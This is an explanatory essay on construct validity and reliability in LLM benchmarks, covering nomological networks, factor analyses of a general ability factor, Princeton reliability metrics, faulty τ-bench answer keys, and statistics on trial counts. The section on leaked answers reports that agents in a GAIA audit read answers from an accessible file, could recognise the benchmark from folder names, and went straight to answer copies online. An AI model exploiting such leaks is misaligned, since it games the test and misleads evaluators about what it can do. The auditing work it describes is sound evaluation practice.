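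Reasoning has no agreed definition, so it is hard to check whether a test measures it. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) recommends a method that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 for psychological tests. They defined a property by its place in a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between that property, other properties and test results.

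A rival account, from the psychologist Denny Borsboom, requires that the property being measured exist and cause the differences in scores. Freiesleben considers this too demanding, because it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute. The network approach requires only that scores follow the predicted pattern.

Freiesleben applies it to reasoning in four steps:

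1. Specify the network. He starts from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, in which reasoning covers tasks such as continuing number sequences, judging syllogisms and planning. In his example, reasoning should go with good working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each task and check it. Two independent benchmarks of sequence continuation, for instance, should produce strongly correlated scores. If an employer wants to use the scores to choose a model for filling in tax forms, someone has to check that they predict success at that.
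3. Combine the task scores into a reasoning score and test the predicted relations across many models.
4. Where predictions and results disagree, change either the benchmarks or the network.

The fourth step is the hardest. Some studies have found models that do very well on reasoning tests and badly on working memory tests. Either the tests are poor, or the two abilities are less closely connected in language models than in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because methods for designing them are still immature. That is reasonable now, but someone who always blamed the benchmarks could protect the theory from any evidence against it. The alternative is to change the network, but that also changes what "reasoning" means, so two groups with different networks could both publish reasoning scores and be measuring different properties.

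Researchers also disagree about whether to start from a theory of human abilities. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that nobody can apply such a theory to language models wholesale without distorting it. Freiesleben accepts that the network for language models may turn out to differ from the human one, but he starts with the human one because people who hear that a model can reason will understand "reason" in its human sense.

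One result favours Kearns. In a 2024 study he describes, Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the tasks on a public leaderboard under abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory and could not get an acceptable fit. However, they matched tasks to abilities by reading the task descriptions, so poor matching may explain the result.

### General ability and model size

Kearns offers a statistical remedy based on factor analysis, which uses a few hidden variables, called factors, to explain the correlations among many test scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the factors plus an error specific to that test. In studies of people, the best-known factor is *g*, or general intelligence, which psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

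Language models show the same pattern. Ilić and Gignac found that a single factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores among 591 models. Kearns analysed 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, including logical deduction, tracking shuffled objects and spotting sarcasm. The average correlation between two kinds of puzzle was 0.64, and in a standard factor model one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the puzzles shared.

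Kearns suspects that this factor mostly reflects model size. Among children aged 4 to 14, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, not because a general ability underlies them. Similarly, larger models do better at almost everything. His "structured capabilities model" therefore lets size influence the hidden abilities, which then influence the scores. It also replaces the usual straight-line relation between ability and score with an S-shaped curve, because accuracy can't exceed 100% or fall far below chance. With this model, the dominant factor disappeared, and three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation.

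Kearns concludes that the general factor was a proxy for size, but his other results count against this. When he used the curve and left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as when he included size. So the curve seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Adjusting the scores for size lowered the average correlation between puzzles only from 0.64 to 0.48, so even among models of similar size, those that did well on one kind of puzzle tended to do well on others.

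Three factors are also compatible with general ability, because the factors may be correlated with each other. In the human theory, *g* sits above several narrower abilities for this reason, but none of the four models that Kearns compared included such a higher factor.

Kearns also tested whether the abilities identified in his analysis predicted scores on a kind of puzzle left out of it. The average error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method, but the difference was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single kind of puzzle.

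The evidence for a general factor in accuracy on puzzles like these is therefore fairly good, even if model size accounts for part of the factor. The correlations may be hard to interpret, though, because the models on a leaderboard are not a random sample of any population. Ilić and Gignac cut their list from 3,862 models to 591 to remove redundant ones, whereas Kearns removed only the 181 with missing results.

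### Looking for a single scale of reliability

A single scale of reasoning reliability would need a common factor in measures of reliability. A general factor in accuracy isn't enough, because two models can have the same accuracy on every kind of puzzle and still differ greatly in how often they repeat a success, as systems A and B do.

The website for the Princeton study of AI agents lists the accuracy of 15 agents, along with their overall scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. The correlations below, calculated from those scores, provide a rough check. The last column estimates what each correlation would be among agents of equal accuracy.

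| Pair of measures | Correlation | With accuracy held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency and predictability | 0.42 | −0.27 |
| Predictability and robustness | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Consistency and robustness | 0.17 | 0.01 |

The three measures are only weakly related, and accuracy seems to account for most of that relation. The agent with the highest robustness score, 0.99, had the lowest outcome consistency, 0.55. Rewording the instructions or breaking a tool barely changed how often the agent succeeded, but it often succeeded on one run of a task and failed on the next.

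Predictability, by contrast, has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, partly because of how the Princeton team calculates it. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and its result (1 for success, 0 for failure), so an agent that always states full confidence gets a predictability score equal to its accuracy. If weak agents are overconfident, as the tracker's calibration scores suggest, predictability will rise with accuracy even if agents get no better at telling their successes from their failures.

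These figures are imprecise because they come from only 15 agents. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation between consistency and robustness runs from about −0.37 to 0.63. The robustness scores also all fall between 0.84 and 0.99, which leaves little variation to correlate with other scores. The data therefore neither support nor rule out a common factor.

Şenol and colleagues found the opposite problem in question answering, where consistency followed accuracy so closely that it was hardly a separate measure. A scale of reliability needs measures that agree with one another but can be distinguished from accuracy, and neither study found such measures.

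Anyone defining reasoning reliability by Freiesleben's method would first have to commit to predictions. For example, a model that is consistent in mathematics should also be consistent in logic puzzles, and should still perform well when either is reworded. Its consistency should be much less closely related to its factual recall or its ability to follow formatting instructions. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised a way to test such predictions in 1959, which the Stanford AIMS Lab recommends for AI. The tester measures several properties, each by several methods. Scores for the same property should agree across methods, and more closely than scores for different properties measured by the same method.

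Kearns's method would need repeated runs from hundreds of systems on many kinds of reasoning problem, and a statistical model that includes each system's size and accuracy. Fifteen agents are far too few, since even a one-factor model would require estimating a weight and an error variance for each of Princeton's twelve metrics, or 24 quantities in all. The developers of many leading commercial models also don't disclose how large the models are.

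Even a strong general factor would not give a ranking that holds for every kind of problem. If two sets of scores follow bell-shaped curves and have a correlation of 0.64, the average in Kearns's data, two systems picked at random will swap places from one set to the other about 28% of the time. A single number might be good enough for comparing a very weak system with a very strong one, but not for comparing two similar systems.

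### Faulty answer keys

All these methods assume that the scores are correct, but Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, one of the two benchmarks in the Princeton study. The errors included wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions.

A faulty answer key affects some measures of reliability more than others. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and always states 90% confidence. Rewording a task lowers the agent's chance to 81%. Now suppose the key is wrong on one task in five, so every attempt at those tasks counts as a failure.

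| Measure | Correct key | One task in five has a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 72% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0 points | 18 points |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The agent now looks overconfident because it is confident in correct answers that the answer key marks wrong. It looks more consistent because it is marked wrong on the faulty tasks every time. Robustness stays the same because it is the ratio of two accuracies, and the faulty tasks lower both by a fifth.

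Rabanser and colleagues compared agents' results on all 50 tasks with their results on the 26 sound ones. On the sound tasks, accuracy was higher and predictability improved for almost every agent, mainly because calibration did. Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve. Some of the gain may have come from removing tasks that were difficult as well as badly marked.

### Leaked and memorised answers

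Even when the answer key is right, a score supports conclusions about other problems only under certain conditions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three that are together sufficient: the test problems are independent of the models, they are drawn independently from one population of problems, and there are enough of them.

GAIA, the other benchmark in the Princeton study, violated the first condition while the agents were working. When the team audited its software, it found three faults:

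- A file in a folder that the agent could open contained the correct answer along with the task.
- The names of the folders holding attachments included the name of the benchmark, so an agent could tell which test it was taking.
- Copies of the answers were online, and because many GAIA tasks require browsing the web, agents could go straight to a copy. The team found many cases of this.

The team removed the answers from the file, disguised the folder names and blocked the common websites that host GAIA, though the block can't cover copies that nobody has found. The audit also uncovered faults that made agents look worse than they were. For example, missing software had made every task with a certain type of spreadsheet impossible.

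A test's answers can also appear in an agent's training data, which is called contamination. Running a problem again can't reveal this, because a model that has memorised the answer may give it correctly every time. Its pass^k will then be 100%, and memory could look like perfectly reliable reasoning.

Bean and colleagues describe a subtler form that can occur even if no model trains on the questions. When a benchmark is popular, developers keep the methods that raise scores on it and drop the others. Over time, their methods come to suit that benchmark, and performance on it improves more than performance elsewhere.

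Testers can keep some problems secret, generate new ones with a program, or put a unique marker in the published files so that developers can find and exclude them from training. They can also look for signs of contamination in the scores, which doesn't require access to anyone's training data. The Stanford AIMS Lab recommends checking for questions that otherwise weak models answer surprisingly well. This works only if some models have not seen the question, because a question they have all seen just looks easy.

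### Prompt, tools and temperature

A score measures a model together with its prompt, tools and settings. Rabanser and colleagues ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out its actions. They note that reliability results could be quite different with another scaffold. For example, the spreadsheet fault in GAIA caused perfectly repeatable failures that a different scaffold would have removed.

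Temperature raises a similar problem. Rabanser and colleagues set it to zero where they could, which they note may overstate reliability for models that are most accurate at a higher temperature, since users would normally run them that way. The temperature of the study's reasoning models couldn't be changed, so they ran at their defaults. Differences in consistency between reasoning models and the others may therefore partly reflect differences in temperature.

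One prompt or scaffold may suit some models better than others, so using the same conditions for every model doesn't make a comparison fair. If each developer chooses the best conditions for its own model, the test instead measures what the model can do after tuning. Either choice is legitimate if the tester reports it, but scores from the two kinds of test should not go in the same ranking. To measure reasoning reliability, it would be better to test each model with several reasonable prompts and scaffolds and report how much the results vary.

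### How many trials a rare failure takes

The third condition, having enough problems, becomes very demanding when failures are rare. Suppose a system fails independently with probability f on each trial. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − f)^n. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below f, a tester needs so many clean trials that a system failing at rate f would manage them at most 5% of the time:

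(1 − f)^n ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f), or roughly 3 / f

For a failure rate below 1%, this gives about 300 trials. If failures do occur, the tester needs more.

| Claim | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate below 1% | 300 trials | 475 trials | 630 trials |
| Failure rate below 0.1% | 3,000 trials | 4,700 trials | 6,300 trials |

A system's true failure rate needs to be well below the claimed rate for the system to have a fair chance of passing. A system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would complete 300 trials without a failure only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

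The answer key must be as reliable as the system being tested. If one answer in a 300-problem key is wrong, a perfect system will be marked as failing that problem. A test that aims to show a failure rate below 0.1% by recording no failures on 3,000 different problems needs all 3,000 answers in its key to be correct. Few benchmarks are likely to meet that standard without repeated checking.

### Why more runs cannot replace more problems

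Three hundred error-free runs of one problem show that the system rarely fails on that problem, but they provide little information about other problems. Even ten runs on each of 30 problems provide much weaker evidence about other problems than the total of 300 runs suggests.

Suppose a system always fails on 5% of problems and always solves the rest. If a tester runs it ten times on each of 30 randomly chosen problems, there is a 21% chance (0.95^30) that the set includes none of the problems it fails. The system then succeeds on all 300 runs, and the tester wrongly concludes that its failure rate is below 1%. With 300 different problems, the chance of seeing no failures is about two in ten million.

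The same point applies to estimating accuracy. If a tester runs each of m randomly chosen problems r times, the error variance of the average score is

V(problems) / m + V(runs) / (m × r)

where V(problems) is the variance of the success probability from one problem to another, and V(runs) is the average of p(1 − p), the variance of a single result on a problem with success probability p. This adapts a formula that the Stanford AIMS Lab gives for tests with several raters. More runs reduce only the second term, while more problems reduce both.

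Systems A and B are again the extremes. All of A's variation is between problems, and all of B's is between runs. A third system, C, has its variation split equally between the two. All three have an accuracy of 50%. The table shows the standard error of the measured accuracy for three ways of allocating 1,000 attempts.

| Design | System A | System C | System B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 problems, 1 run each | 1.6 points | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
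| 100 problems, 10 runs each | 5.0 points | 3.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 10 problems, 100 runs each | 15.8 points | 11.2 points | 1.6 points |

Running 1,000 different problems once each is never worse for estimating accuracy than repeating fewer problems, but it can't distinguish A from B. A study of reliability therefore has to repeat problems at least once. Two runs per problem are enough to estimate how often results disagree on average, and 500 problems with two runs each is a sensible use of 1,000 attempts for that purpose. Measuring the success probability on a particular problem, or pass^k for a large k, takes many more runs per problem.

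The 26 sound tasks in τ-bench are few by this standard. Suppose that an agent always solves about 80% of tasks of this kind and always fails the others. With 26 tasks, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 7.8 percentage points. Running each task a thousand times instead of five would not reduce it. With GAIA's 165 tasks, the standard error would be 3.1 points.
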